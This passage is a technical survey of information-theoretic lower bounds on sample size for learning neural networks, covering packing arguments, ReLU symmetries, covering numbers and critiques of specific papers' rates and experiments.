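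Arunan J also fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on 500 examples per task, with ranks from 1 to 128 and seven random seeds. On sentiment classification, DistilBERT had its lowest validation loss at rank 8 and RoBERTa at rank 32. At rank 128, the loss rose from 0.385 to 0.519 for DistilBERT and from 0.271 to 0.642 for RoBERTa, whose accuracy fell from 90 to 65 percent. On a paraphrase task, the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. These results concern a particular training method and don't measure the minimum amount of data needed. In a simulation of the linear model, a method that penalizes high rank had the same error at every permitted rank from the true one upward. All the language-model runs used the same learning rate, so RoBERTa's failure at rank 128 may reflect unstable training rather than too little data.

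## Bounds that grow with the number of weights

For a shared filter or a low-rank change, the output was linear in the weights that varied, and the minimum sample size was proportional to their number. The output of a deep ReLU network is not linear in its weights, but the same approach can still be tried by moving each weight of one network slightly up or down and applying Fano's inequality to the resulting class of networks.

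### Moving every weight up or down

Let the network have W weights, with starting values θ₀. Moving each weight up or down by a small step δ gives 2^W new networks, one for each pattern of signs. Many pairs of patterns differ in only a few signs, and confusing such a pair causes little error. The *Varshamov–Gilbert lemma*, a result from coding theory, guarantees a subset of at least 2^(W/8) patterns in which any two differ in at least W/8 positions.

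The lemma can be proved by going through the patterns one by one and keeping each one that differs in at least W/8 positions from all those already kept. Every pattern is then within W/8 positions of a kept one. At most 2^(0.544W) patterns lie that close to any given pattern, where 0.544 is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/8. Since there are 2^W patterns in total, at least 2^(0.456W) must have been kept, which is more than the lemma requires.

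Measure the distance between two functions by the root-mean-square difference of their outputs, and suppose that near θ₀ it tracks the change in the weights:

a‖θ − θ′‖² ≤ ‖f_θ − f_θ′‖² ≤ b‖θ − θ′‖²

for some positive numbers a and b. A map with this property is called *bi-Lipschitz*. The bound then takes four steps:

1. Two kept patterns differ in at least W/8 weights, by 2δ each. Their squared function distance is at least a · 4δ² · W/8 = aδ²W/2.
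2. Every kept network differs from the starting network by δ in each weight, so its squared function distance from the start is at most bδ²W. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², n examples carry at most nbδ²W/(2σ²) nats.
3. The log-cardinality is at least (W/8) log 2. Setting δ² = σ²(W − 16) log 2/(8nbW) makes the error probability at least 1/2.
4. By the rounding argument, a wrong name implies a squared error of at least a quarter of the squared separation, or aδ²W/8. The expected squared error is therefore at least aδ²W/16, which equals

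(a/b) · σ²(W − 16) log 2/(128n).

This bound is of order σ²W/n if a/b is bounded below. Doubling the effect of every weight leaves a/b unchanged, but the bound becomes weak if some changes to the weights affect the output far more than others. The sample must also be large enough for δ to stay in the region where the bi-Lipschitz condition holds.

In a linear model with 1,000 independent standard normal inputs, a = b = 1. With σ = 1, reaching an expected squared error of 0.01 requires at least 533 examples, while least squares needs about 101,000.

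### A rate for deep ReLU networks

*A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (Ganguli and Constantinescu, 2026) applies this method to ReLU networks on the unit circle. The input is a random angle, and the output is a function of that angle, plus noise. The function is a composition of L layers, each a ReLU network with one hidden layer of at most w units.

A number R limits both the size of the outputs and the sum of the layers' *variation norms*. For a layer with one input and one output, this norm has three parts: the sum, over hidden units, of the absolute value of the product of the incoming and outgoing weights; the size of the output at 0; and the size of the change in output between 0 and 1.

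Ganguli and Constantinescu put the number of weights on the order of Lw². This requires each layer to pass about w numbers to the next, because if each passed only one, the network would have only about 3Lw weights in total.

They set the noise variance proportional to R² and consider n ≥ L²w² log(Lw). Their theorem places the minimax squared error between the orders of

Lw²R²/n and L²w²R² log(Lwn)/n.

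The lower rate is R²W/n, which is the rate σ²W/n from the packing argument with R² in place of the noise variance σ². For L = 10 and w = 20, the two rates are 4,000R²/n and 40,000R²/n, ignoring constants and the logarithm.

The upper rate comes from the VC dimension, which for deep ReLU networks can exceed the number of weights by a factor of about L. Ganguli and Constantinescu attribute the gap between the upper and lower rates to this extra factor. They conjecture that the lower rate is the true one but see no way to close the gap with current tools. The networks known to reach the larger VC dimension store many bits in single weights, which Ganguli and Constantinescu say grow with depth and violate the norm limit. Lowering the upper rate would take a complexity bound that is linear in depth when the sum of the norms is limited, but existing bounds depend on the product of the norms.

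The paper mainly argues that a standard kernel method needs exponentially more data than the best estimator on some targets. This comparison uses only the upper rate, so problems with the lower rate do not affect it.

### The starting network

The proof of the lower rate starts from a "generic" network, which the supplement defines as one where the map from weights to functions is locally bi-Lipschitz. According to the supplement, this holds for almost all architectures because each layer is locally injective in its weights.

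Rescaling rules this out. Suppose a hidden unit has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight all equal to 1, and let δ = 0.1. One sign pattern raises the first two and lowers the third, and the opposite pattern does the reverse. The unit's contributions to the output are

0.9 · max(0, 1.1x + 1.1) and 1.1 · max(0, 0.9x + 0.9).

Both equal 0.99 · max(0, x + 1), although all three weights differ. With other starting values, two sign patterns rarely cancel exactly, but each hidden unit's weights can still change in some direction without changing the function. The constant a is therefore zero at every starting point, and no ReLU network with a hidden layer is generic in this sense.

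Fixing one nonzero incoming weight of each hidden unit and varying only the others avoids this problem. Any rescaling would change the fixed weight, so no two hypotheses can differ only by a rescaling. With H hidden units, this leaves W − H weights to vary.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove that W − H, the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, is the right parameter count for a fixed architecture with at least two units in every hidden layer. As n grows, the worst-case squared error is at least about σ²(W − H)/n, and least squares comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate. A network with one input and ten hidden layers of 20 units has 3,841 weights and 200 hidden units, so subtracting H lowers the count by only 5 percent.

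A randomly chosen starting network may still be a poor choice. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that the average number of linear pieces along a line in a randomly initialized ReLU network is proportional to the number of units, and their experiments found about one piece per unit. A continuous function with k linear pieces is determined by 2k numbers: k slopes, k − 1 breakpoints and one height. The function of a typical 200-unit network with one input can therefore change in only about 400 independent directions, even though 3,641 weights remain after the correction for rescaling.

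For networks with more inputs, *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) estimates how often a random network has no redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling. Its experiments suggest that this probability falls towards 0 as depth increases and rises towards 1 as width and input dimension increase.

Proving a worst-case bound requires only one good starting network, and Deng and colleagues show that suitable ones exist. Their result does not show how a/b changes as the network grows.

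### Constants that depend on depth

Ganguli and Constantinescu call the constants in their theorem absolute, meaning independent of L, w and R. The supplement gives no bound on a/b that would justify this. Their definitions imply that the lower constant cannot be absolute when R is smaller than L, a case they do not discuss.

A layer's variation norm is at least as large as its steepest slope, so the slope of the whole function is at most the product of the L layers' norms. If the norms add up to at most R, their product is at most (R/L)^L. For L = 20 and R = 10, this bound is about one millionth, so every function in the class is almost constant.

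An estimator can then ignore the inputs and output the average label. With noise variance R² = 100, its squared error is about 100/n. For w = 20, the theorem's lower rate is 800,000/n. At n = 1,000,000, which meets the theorem's condition, the constant multiplying this rate would have to be below 1/1,000. If R stays at L/2, the constant must approach zero as L grows.

For this architecture, a lower rate with a constant of 1/100 could hold only with at least about 10^15 examples, when the function's tiny variation starts to become detectable. The rate for a fixed architecture may therefore be of little use for judging practical sample sizes.

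### How many networks can be told apart

Sign patterns are only one way to build a packing. The largest packing at distance ε has between N(ε) and N(ε/2) members, where the *covering number* N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain every function in the class.

*Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) gives the order of log N(ε) for three kinds of network with width at most w, depth at most L and inputs between 0 and 1. The logarithms here are base 2.

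| Weights | Order of log N(ε) |
|---|---|
| Real numbers up to B in size, B ≥ 1 | w²L · (log(1/ε) + L log(B(w + 1))) |
| The same, with at most s nonzero | min{s, w²L} · (log(1/ε) + L log(B(w + 1))) |
| Stored with a bits before the binary point and b after | w²L · min{a + b, log(1/ε) + L log(2^a(w + 1))} |

For sparse networks, the lower bound has a smaller width inside the logarithm than the upper bound, so the two can differ by a logarithmic factor. The lower bounds also hold only for large enough networks, with w and L at least 60 in the first row. The constants left out of the stated orders differ widely. In the first row, they are 30 for the upper bound and about 10^(−8) for the lower bound.

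The factor w²L is roughly the number of weights. Ou and Bölcskei cover the class by rounding every weight to a grid. Covering the class to within ε adds log(1/ε) bits per weight. A rounding error can also grow by a factor of about B(w + 1) in each layer, which adds the term proportional to L.

The second term in the minimum has no effect at ordinary precision. With 60 layers of 60 units and weights below 4 in absolute value, it is more than 400 bits per weight. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the log-cardinality is at most of order 32 bits per weight, however small ε is. This is the same kind of count as for the finite classes used for exact recovery.

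As in sparse regression, a larger log-cardinality does not always mean that learning takes more data. In the proof of the lower bound for real weights, Ou and Bölcskei use about half of the layers to build zigzag functions of a single input, with equally spaced breakpoints and freely chosen heights. The remaining layers multiply the output by a very large number. This scaling allows many more hypotheses and produces the extra factor of L, but it does not make nearby functions harder to tell apart.

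The zigzags nevertheless provide a sound version of the lower rate. If K is w/20 squared times L/60, with both fractions rounded down, the networks can set K heights independently. For a uniform input, the squared distance between two zigzags is between 1/6 and 1 times the sum of the squared height differences, divided by the number of intervals. The ratio a/b is therefore at least 1/6 for every depth and width. Moving heights up and down instead of weights gives an expected squared error of at least

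σ²(K − 16) log 2/(768n),

with a natural logarithm, for any n ≥ σ². Ou and Bölcskei do not state this bound, but it follows from their construction. It has order σ²Lw²/n for large networks with bounded weights, and its constant, though very small, does not depend on L or w.

### The extra factor of depth

Another result of Ou and Bölcskei suggests that the extra factor of L in the upper rate is sometimes real. They consider all functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with values between −1 and 1 and slopes of at most 1. Networks with weights of at most 1 can approximate every such function to within an error of order 1/(w²L² log w). Because the error falls as 1/L² rather than 1/L, a deep network can reproduce more independent features than it has weights.

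To turn this into a lower bound, place m triangular bumps side by side, each 1/m wide and 1/(2m) high, and let each point up or down. If m is a small enough multiple of w²L² log w, the networks can copy every pattern closely enough to keep the patterns distinct. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, with m in place of W, gives at least 2^(m/8) well-separated hypotheses, each at a squared distance of order 1/m² from the zero function. Fano's inequality then forces a squared error of order 1/m² when n is of order σ²m³. At that sample size, 1/m² is of the same order as σ²m/n, so the error is at least of order

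σ²L²w² log w/n.

This calculation, which is not in either paper, conflicts with the conjecture of Ganguli and Constantinescu. When all weights are at most 1, each layer's variation norm is bounded by a constant that depends only on w. These networks therefore belong to Ganguli and Constantinescu's class if R is a large enough multiple of L. For such R, the conjectured rate is too low by a factor of about L at some sample sizes that the theorem covers.

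The extra factor can fade as n grows. For a fixed architecture with weights up to B, the upper bound of Deng and colleagues for least squares is, leaving out smaller terms, proportional to

(W − H) · (log n + L log(2Bw))/n.

The term with L dominates until n is exponentially large in L. After that, the bound depends on depth mainly through the number of weights.

### The average over random networks

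The networks that copy arbitrary patterns of bumps have carefully chosen weights, which a random draw would almost never produce. Jeon and Van Roy study the average case instead in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Deep Learning* (2022). They draw the true weights from a known distribution and ask how well the best observer can predict.

The observer sees the examples one at a time and states a probability distribution for each output before seeing it. The error is the KL divergence of the true output distribution from the stated one. The best prediction averages the predictions of all networks, weighting each network by its probability given the data so far. Its total expected error over T examples, in nats, equals the mutual information between the network and those examples, which is the expected amount the observer learns about the network.

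Their bounds use the *rate-distortion function* H_ε. This is the least information about the network that a simplified description can contain if predictions based on it are to have an average error of at most ε. For every T,

max over ε of min{H_ε, εT} ≤ total error ≤ min over ε of (H_ε + εT).

The upper bound holds because an observer who had the description would make an error of at most ε per example, and not having it adds at most H_ε to the total. The lower bound uses the fact that the expected error never rises from one example to the next. If it is still above ε after T examples, the total is at least εT. Otherwise, the examples serve as a description with error at most ε, so they carry at least H_ε nats of information. The total error equals this information, so it is also at least H_ε.

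The number of examples needed to reduce the average error per example to ε therefore lies between H_ε/ε and about 2H_(ε/2)/ε. For a linear model with 1,000 independent Gaussian weights whose variances add up to 1, standard normal inputs and σ = 1, H_ε is about 500 log(1/(2ε)) nats when ε is small. At ε = 0.005, which corresponds to a squared error of about 0.01, the bounds are roughly 460,000 and 1.06 million examples. Both exceed the least-squares figure because the average includes the large errors on early examples.

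For a ReLU network with L layers of width w and d inputs, Jeon and Van Roy prove that the required number of examples is at most of order

(Lw² + dw)/ε,

up to logarithms. This is roughly linear in the number of weights, whereas bounds based on the VC dimension have an additional factor of L.

Jeon and Van Roy avoid this factor by analyzing each layer separately. Worst-case analyses often assume that every layer amplifies earlier errors as much as possible. A random square matrix with entries of variance 1/w can stretch some vectors by a factor of about 2, so ten such layers could multiply an error by up to 1,024. On average, though, the matrix leaves the squared length of a vector unchanged, and the ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. They can therefore allow each layer an error of ε/L and add up the information needed for each layer.

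A lower bound on the average error also applies to the worst-case error, but an upper bound does not. The result for random ReLU networks is therefore compatible with the larger worst-case error for patterns of bumps. The random-network result also assumes that the observer knows the distribution of the weights and can average over all networks, which is usually infeasible.

The general bounds are both upper and lower, but for ReLU networks Jeon and Van Roy bound H_ε only from above, so their result doesn't show that the average data requirement grows with the number of weights. For networks with a single input, Hanin and Rolnick's piece count suggests that the requirement could be closer to Lw than to Lw².

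In a second model, the data requirement barely depends on the number of weights. Each layer is a weighted sum of N fixed functions, and the sizes of the weights have a fixed sum. The weights come from a distribution that concentrates most of this sum on a few functions, with a parameter c controlling how many. The required number of examples is then at most

2cL² log(2N)/(σ²ε²).

Increasing N from a million to a billion raises this bound by less than 50 percent.

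## ReLU networks judged by their predictions

Worst-case bounds can also use a limit on the total size of the weights instead of the number of weights. Jiao and colleagues treat the two as separate ways of controlling a network's complexity. Limits on size can give useful guarantees even when a network has more weights than training examples. If the aim is only to predict well, any weights that compute nearly the right function will do, so the symmetries that rule out exact recovery no longer matter.

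### A fixed budget for the weights

Golestaneh, Taheri and Lederer (2024), in *How Many Samples Are Needed to Train a Deep Neural Network?*, apply Fano's inequality to deep ReLU networks with limits on the size of their weights. The network has L hidden layers and no biases. Its d inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The *ℓ1 norm* of a vector or matrix is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Each row of the first weight matrix has an ℓ1 norm of at most 1, and the ℓ1 norms of the other L matrices add up to at most v.

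The product of those L norms is largest when all of them are equal, so it is at most

V = (v/L)^L.

The theorem states that, for large enough d, the worst-case expected squared error of every estimator is at least of order

σV√(log d / n).

Reducing the squared error to ε² therefore requires on the order of σ²V² log d/ε⁴ examples. The number of weights does not appear in this expression, and the number of inputs enters only through its logarithm. Golestaneh and colleagues contrast this with least squares in linear regression, where the number of examples needed grows only as 1/ε². They conclude that the error of deep ReLU networks trained with n examples generally falls as 1/√n rather than 1/n, which would explain why deep learning needs so much data.

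### Building the packing

The hypotheses are networks that add up a few of their inputs, after setting negative values to zero.

1. Let unit k of the first hidden layer read only input k, so that it outputs max(0, x_k). These d features are the same in every hypothesis.
2. Pick λ of the d features. The second weight matrix adds them together in a single unit, with weight v/(Lλ) each, and every later matrix has a single nonzero weight of v/L. All these weights and features are non-negative, so the later ReLUs change nothing and the last L matrices act as one linear map. The output is (V/λ) · (sum of max(0, x_k) over the chosen features).
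3. A result from coding theory, similar to the Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, supplies the sets. For λ up to d/10, there are at least √(d choose λ) sets of λ features such that any two sets differ in at least λ/5 places. The log-cardinality is therefore at least (λ/2) log(d/λ).
4. If two sets differ in m places, the squared distance between their networks is 0.341mV²/λ², where 0.341 is the variance of max(0, x_k). The packing's squared separation is therefore at least 0.068V²/λ.
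5. As the reference, take the network that gives every feature the same weight, V/d. Each hypothesis is within a squared distance of 0.341V²/λ of it, so one example carries at most 0.17V²/(σ²λ) nats.

Spreading the same budget over more features makes the log-cardinality of the class grow roughly in proportion to λ, while the information per example shrinks like 1/λ. The largest sample size at which Fano's inequality still guarantees an error therefore grows roughly like λ². That error shrinks like 1/λ, so it is of order 1/√n.

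The table shows this for V = σ = 1 and d = 784, the number of pixels in an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It uses the reference network from step 5. Golestaneh and colleagues instead bound the information by the largest distance between two hypotheses, which gives smaller constants.

| Active features λ | Log-cardinality (nats) | Nats per example | Largest n covered | Squared error at least |
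|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.7 | 0.0168 | 720 | 0.00085 |
| 20 | 45.4 | 0.0083 | 2,600 | 0.00043 |
| 40 | 77.6 | 0.0040 | 9,400 | 0.00021 |
| 78 | 125.5 | 0.0020 | 31,500 | 0.00011 |

Step 2 differs from the example that Golestaneh and colleagues give. They keep the chosen features in separate units until the last layer, so every layer has to divide its budget among them. With two features, L = 3 and v = 3, each feature has a coefficient of 1/8, compared with 1/2 if the network adds the features first. In general, the coefficients are too small by a factor of λ^(L−1). Their proof treats this factor as a constant, but λ grows with n. Adding the features first fixes this and leaves the rate as stated.

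### Sparse regression inside a network

When the first layer is fixed and the later layers act as a linear map, each hypothesis is a sparse linear regression model with features max(0, x_k). An estimator can choose some wrong features and still predict well, whereas support recovery would require it to find the active ones.

The argument barely depends on the ReLU. Replacing max(0, x_k) with x_k changes only the variance in steps 4 and 5, from 0.341 to 1. Ordinary linear regression therefore has the same lower bound, of order 1/√n, if the absolute values of its weights add up to at most V. The slow rate comes from having many inputs and this limit on the ℓ1 norm, not from depth or nonlinearity.

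A slower rate can still come with a smaller error. With 784 inputs, 2,000 examples and σ = 1, least squares has an expected squared error of 784/1,215, or about 0.65. With an ℓ1 limit of V = 1, √(log d / n) is about 0.06. The limit rules out most of the weight settings that least squares allows, so moderate accuracy takes far fewer examples. Least squares reaches a comparable error only when n is of order d²/log d.

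Golestaneh and colleagues adapted their packing from a construction for networks with one hidden layer. Klusowski and Barron (2017), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets*, use inputs that are uniform between −1 and 1, and hidden units that compute waves √2 sin(πθ·x). The entries of θ are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to at most v₀. Apart from pairs with opposite θ, these waves are uncorrelated. Each hypothesis adds up a chosen set of waves, with equal weights that sum to v₁. With noise variance 1 and d larger than v₀, the minimax squared error is at least of order

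√(v₀ v₁² log(1 + d/v₀) / n).

The number of waves grows roughly like d^v₀. For d = 784 and v₀ = 3, there are more than 80 million waves to choose from, whereas the deep packing has only 784 features.

Klusowski and Barron extend the bound to more familiar activations by writing a sine wave as a weighted average of step functions or of clipped linear functions. A clipped linear function equals z between −1 and 1 and stays constant outside that range. Because it is a difference of two ReLUs minus a constant, the bound also holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and biases. Another version of their proof covers polynomial activations with Gaussian inputs. It uses the coding result twice, once to choose distinct directions in the input space and once to choose which of them are active. The directions can still be fairly closely aligned, but a polynomial of high enough degree makes the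 units' outputs nearly uncorrelated.

In 2017 the upper and lower bounds still did not match for networks with many more inputs than examples. The upper bounds that Klusowski and Barron cite for greedy training, which adds one unit at a time, fell only as n^(−1/4) with noisy labels, while their lower bound fell as n^(−1/2).

### How long the 1/√n rate lasts

The coding result requires λ to be at most d/10, and λ has to grow with n. The packing therefore supports the bound only up to a certain sample size. Golestaneh and colleagues remark that d must be large enough but do not work out this limit. Substituting their value of λ into the condition gives

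n ≤ σ²d² log d / (32κ²τ²V²).

κ describes how much the distances between hypotheses vary, and τ is the factor by which the coefficients fall short of V/λ. If σ, κ, τ and V are all 1 and d = 784, the limit is about 128,000 examples. This figure follows from the proof but does not appear in the paper.

The value κ = 1 is too optimistic, because two sets of features can differ in as few as λ/5 places or as many as 2λ. That range gives κ² ≈ 17 and lowers the limit to about 7,500. Using the exact distances and the better reference from the table raises the limit to about 31,500.

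The proof also takes the log-cardinality to be at least (λ/4) log d. Klusowski and Barron derive this bound for λ up to the square root of the number of features, a condition that Golestaneh and colleagues leave out. Restoring the condition, with the other constants still at 1, would lower the limit from 128,000 to about 16,000. For d = 784 the condition hardly matters, because at λ = 78 the exact count is only about 3 percent below the simplified one. For much larger d, the factor log d gradually disappears from the bound as λ approaches d/10.

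Beyond the limit, the budget can't be spread over more features, so the hypotheses use less of it and the lower bound falls as σ²d/n. This is the earlier σ²W/n bound with only d weights free to vary. Least squares on the d known features achieves the same rate, so for this set of networks the error falls as 1/n once n is large. With V = σ = 1, the 1/√n bound from the table, if extended, would exceed the error of least squares after about 1.6 billion examples.

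The limit of order d² comes from this packing, not from ReLU networks in general. The first layer could also compute features that combine several inputs, and a longer list of features lets λ grow further, as in the construction of Klusowski and Barron. But the exponent 1/2 is not exact for any fixed number of inputs. For networks with one hidden layer, unlimited width and a limit on the total weight, the squared error falls as n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), up to logarithms, which gives an exponent of 0.58 for d = 8 and 0.501 for d = 784. If the width is also fixed, the number of weights is finite and the rate eventually becomes 1/n, again up to a logarithm.

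Golestaneh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work obtained rates of 1/n, but they call its assumptions very strict because it required bounded weights and outputs, though their own norm budget already bounds every weight. The 1/√n rate describes problems where n is small compared with the number of features the network could use, and it does not show that deep networks are generally slower than classical methods.

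### Depth at a fixed budget

For a given total budget v, the factor V grows with depth L until L is about v/e, where e ≈ 2.718, and then shrinks rapidly. The next table uses v = 12 and d = 784, with σ, κ and τ equal to 1. Its last column gives the sample sizes for which λ lies between 1 and d/10.

| Hidden layers L | V | Sample sizes covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Up to 890 |
| 2 | 36 | Up to 99 |
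| 4 | 81 | Up to 19 |
| 8 | 25.6 | Up to 195 |
| 12 | 1 | 21 to 128,000 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 1.6 · 10^10 to 9.6 · 10^13 |

With four layers, the signal can be so much stronger than the noise that 20 examples are enough to tell apart all the networks in the packing. With 20 layers, every network in the packing is so close to zero that always predicting zero gives almost no error, and the bound is uninformative until there are billions of examples. The same thing happened in Ganguli and Constantinescu's class when the norm limit was small compared with the depth.

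Real networks have much larger norms. For example, a network might have four hidden layers of 128 units and one output, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/128, a common initialization for ReLU networks. The norms of its last four matrices add up to about 4,900, so V is about 2 · 10^12. At noise variance 1, the packing does not support the 1/√n bound at any sample size. A budget that large still allows functions that are hard to learn, but proving this would require a different packing.

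### Fitting curves to real data

Golestaneh and colleagues also trained nine networks on four datasets, increasing the number of training examples in steps and measuring the loss on test data.

| Dataset | Training examples available | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | One hidden layer and four hidden layers of 128 units; a convolutional network |
| Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing | 60,000 | One hidden layer and three hidden layers of 100 units; a convolutional network |
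| CIFAR10, small color photographs | 50,000 | One hidden layer of 1,000 units; a convolutional network |
| California housing prices | 15,000 | Five hidden layers of 300 units |

For each network, they fitted two curves to the test loss, c₁ + α/√n and c₂ + β/n, choosing positive constants that minimized the sum of squared differences. The first curve fitted better in every case.

This is evidence that the test loss fell more slowly than 1/n over the sample sizes they tried. It does not single out the exponent 1/2, because they compared only 1/2 and 1. A loss that fell as n^(−0.3) or n^(−0.6) would also be closer to the n^(−1/2) curve than to the 1/n curve. Fitting the exponent as a third free parameter would have been more informative.

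The housing data make the connection with the theorem doubtful. They have only eight inputs, and the packing needs at least ten, because λ must be at least 1 and at most d/10. With d = 8, the formula for the largest sample size gives about four examples. Yet the 1/√n curve fitted better at thousands of examples, so something other than this packing must have caused the slow decline, possibly the training method or a price function that is hard to approximate.

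The theorem also concerns the best estimator on the worst network in a class, with Gaussian inputs and squared error. The experiments used one training procedure on natural data, and for the three image datasets the loss was cross-entropy, which penalizes low predicted probabilities for the correct class. A lower bound for the best estimator allows a particular method's error to decline more slowly.

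### Networks where gradient descent can settle

A class of ReLU networks can also be defined without an explicit norm budget. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) start from the solutions that gradient descent can reach in networks with one hidden layer of any width.

Gradient descent with step size η repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient of the training loss from the weights. For the one-dimensional loss hθ²/2, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. If the curvature h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. With many weights, the same condition applies to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. Liang and colleagues call a minimum *stable* if this eigenvalue is at most 2/η, so with a larger step size, only flatter minima are stable.

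Stability limits the function that the network computes. Any hidden unit can take the form a · max(0, u·x − t), where u has length 1 and t is the distance from the origin at which the unit switches on. The usual norm for such networks adds up |a| over all units. Stability bounds only a weighted version, the sum of |a| · g, where g depends on how often and how strongly the unit is active on the training inputs. For a stable minimum with inputs in the unit ball, this sum is at most

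1/η − 1/2 + 2√(2 · training loss).

If the inputs are uniform in the ball, g is of order (1 − |t|)^(d+2). The share of the ball where a unit is active shrinks like (1 − t)^((d+1)/2) as t approaches 1. g contains the square of that share, multiplied by the unit's average output when active, which adds another factor of 1 − t. In ten dimensions, a unit that switches on at t = 0.9 has a g of about 10^(−12), so it can have a very large output weight and hardly affect the sum.

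For the lower bound, Liang and colleagues consider all functions on the ball whose absolute value is at most B and whose weighted norm is at most C. The true function is in this class, and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance σ².

### Caps at the edge of the ball

The packing for this class uses units that switch on just inside the surface of the ball. Let B = C = 1 and take the unit

(1/ε²) · max(0, u·x − (1 − ε²)).

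The unit's output is zero outside a cap of height ε² and width of order ε around the point u, and it rises to 1 at u. The cap's volume is of order ε² · ε^(d−1) = ε^(d+1), and so is the unit's mean squared output. On the order of ε^(−(d−1)) such caps fit on the sphere without overlapping.

Each hypothesis is the sum of the units, with a positive or negative sign for each cap. One unit contributes ε^(−2) · ε^(2(d+2)) = ε^(2d+2) to the weighted norm, so together they contribute about ε^(d+3), far below the limit of 1. Without the weights, their norm would be of order ε^(−(d+1)), and a fixed limit on the norm would rule them out.

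The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma keeps a subset of sign patterns in which any two differ on a constant fraction of the caps. Its log-cardinality is of order ε^(−(d−1)). Two such patterns are separated by a squared distance of order

ε^(−(d−1)) · ε^(d+1) = ε²,

and each example carries at most on the order of ε²/σ² nats. By Fano's inequality, an error of this size is unavoidable as long as nε²/σ² is at most of order ε^(−(d−1)), which means

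n up to order σ²/ε^(d+1).

This condition arises because the observer needs roughly σ² examples inside a cap to find its sign, and only a fraction of order ε^(d+1) of all examples fall there. Examples from the rest of the ball don't help, because the signs are independent. Solving the condition for ε² gives a minimax squared error of at least order (σ²/n)^(2/(d+1)) for d ≥ 2.

Halving ε multiplies the required sample size by 2^(d+1), a factor that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Under an ordinary norm limit, the factor is at most 16.

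| Inputs d | Factor for caps | Factor with a norm limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 64 | 10 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 12 |
| 20 | 2 million | 13 |

These factors describe how quickly the error falls, but the bound also contains constants that depend on d. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, always predicting zero gives a squared error below 0.001 on every hypothesis, because the functions are nonzero only in thin caps. In high dimensions, the packing shows that the last part of the error is extremely hard to remove, but not that a moderately good prediction needs exponentially many examples.

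Liang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error of stable minima that fit each training label at least as well as the true function does. The squared error of these minima at the training inputs falls at least as fast as n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 5, the exponent is about 0.10 in this bound and 0.33 in the lower bound, so the exact rate is still unknown.

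In simulations the true function was linear, the noise variance was 1 and n ranged from 32 to 512. With a step size of 0.2, the exponent of the error's decline with n dropped to about 0.1 at five inputs. With a smaller step size and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, it stayed above 0.5. Least squares with five inputs and a constant would have had an error of about 6/n, so the slow decline in these runs came from the solutions that gradient descent found, not from a minimax limit on learning a linear function.

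Those solutions resembled the hard functions in the proof. In a run with ten inputs, 512 examples and 2,048 hidden units, training with a step size of 0.9 produced units that were active on at most 10 percent of the data but kept large weights. Liang and colleagues call this *neural shattering*. The mean squared error was 1.105, about as large as the noise variance. With weight decay, it was 0.055.

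### How packing growth sets the rate

In each of these classes, the rate depends on how quickly the number of distinguishable functions grows as the required distance ε shrinks. Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, turned this into a general rule. Let M(ε) be the size of the largest packing at distance ε. For regression with bounded functions and Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the minimax squared error is of the order of the ε² that solves

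ε² = log M(ε) / n.

The class has to be rich enough that halving ε increases log M(ε) by at least a constant factor.

Their lower bound uses a covering of the whole class, so it needs no handpicked set of close hypotheses. Choose ε so that the logarithm of the number of reference distributions needed to cover the class to within divergence ε² equals nε². By the covering bound on mutual information, n examples then carry at most 2nε² nats. Next, choose a packing with a log-cardinality of 4nε² + 2 log 2. Fano's inequality gives an error probability of at least

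1 − (2nε² + log 2)/(4nε² + 2 log 2) = 1/2.

Under the stated conditions, the distance between members of this packing is of the same order as ε, and an upper bound based on the same covering matches the result.

If log M(ε) grows like ε^(−r), the rule gives ε^(2+r) = 1/n, so the squared error falls as n^(−2/(2+r)). The table applies this to the classes above and, as a standard comparison, to functions with β bounded derivatives, for which Jiao and colleagues give the classical rate. The table omits the noise variance and constants.

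| Class | Growth of log M(ε) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| λ active features out of d | (V/ε)² log d | V√(log d / n) |
| One hidden ReLU layer with a norm limit | ε^(−2d/(d+3)) | n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) |
| Functions with β bounded derivatives | ε^(−d/β) | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) |
| Caps at the edge of the ball | ε^(−(d−1)) | n^(−2/(d+1)) |

The rule does not cover a network with a fixed number of weights W, because the network's log packing number grows only like W log(1/ε). Halving ε adds a constant amount to that number instead of multiplying it by a constant factor. Applying the rule anyway would give W/n with an extra logarithm. The small-ball packing used for convolutional filters avoids this logarithm.

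As ε shrinks, the log packing number in Golestaneh and colleagues' construction grows first like 1/ε² and then logarithmically in 1/ε. While ε² is well above V²/d, halving ε quadruples the number of features that can be active. Once about a tenth of the features are active, a smaller ε only allows finer differences between their d coefficients. When V and σ are 1, the growth changes at a sample size of order d², up to a logarithmic factor, and the rate for these networks changes there from 1/√n to 1/n.
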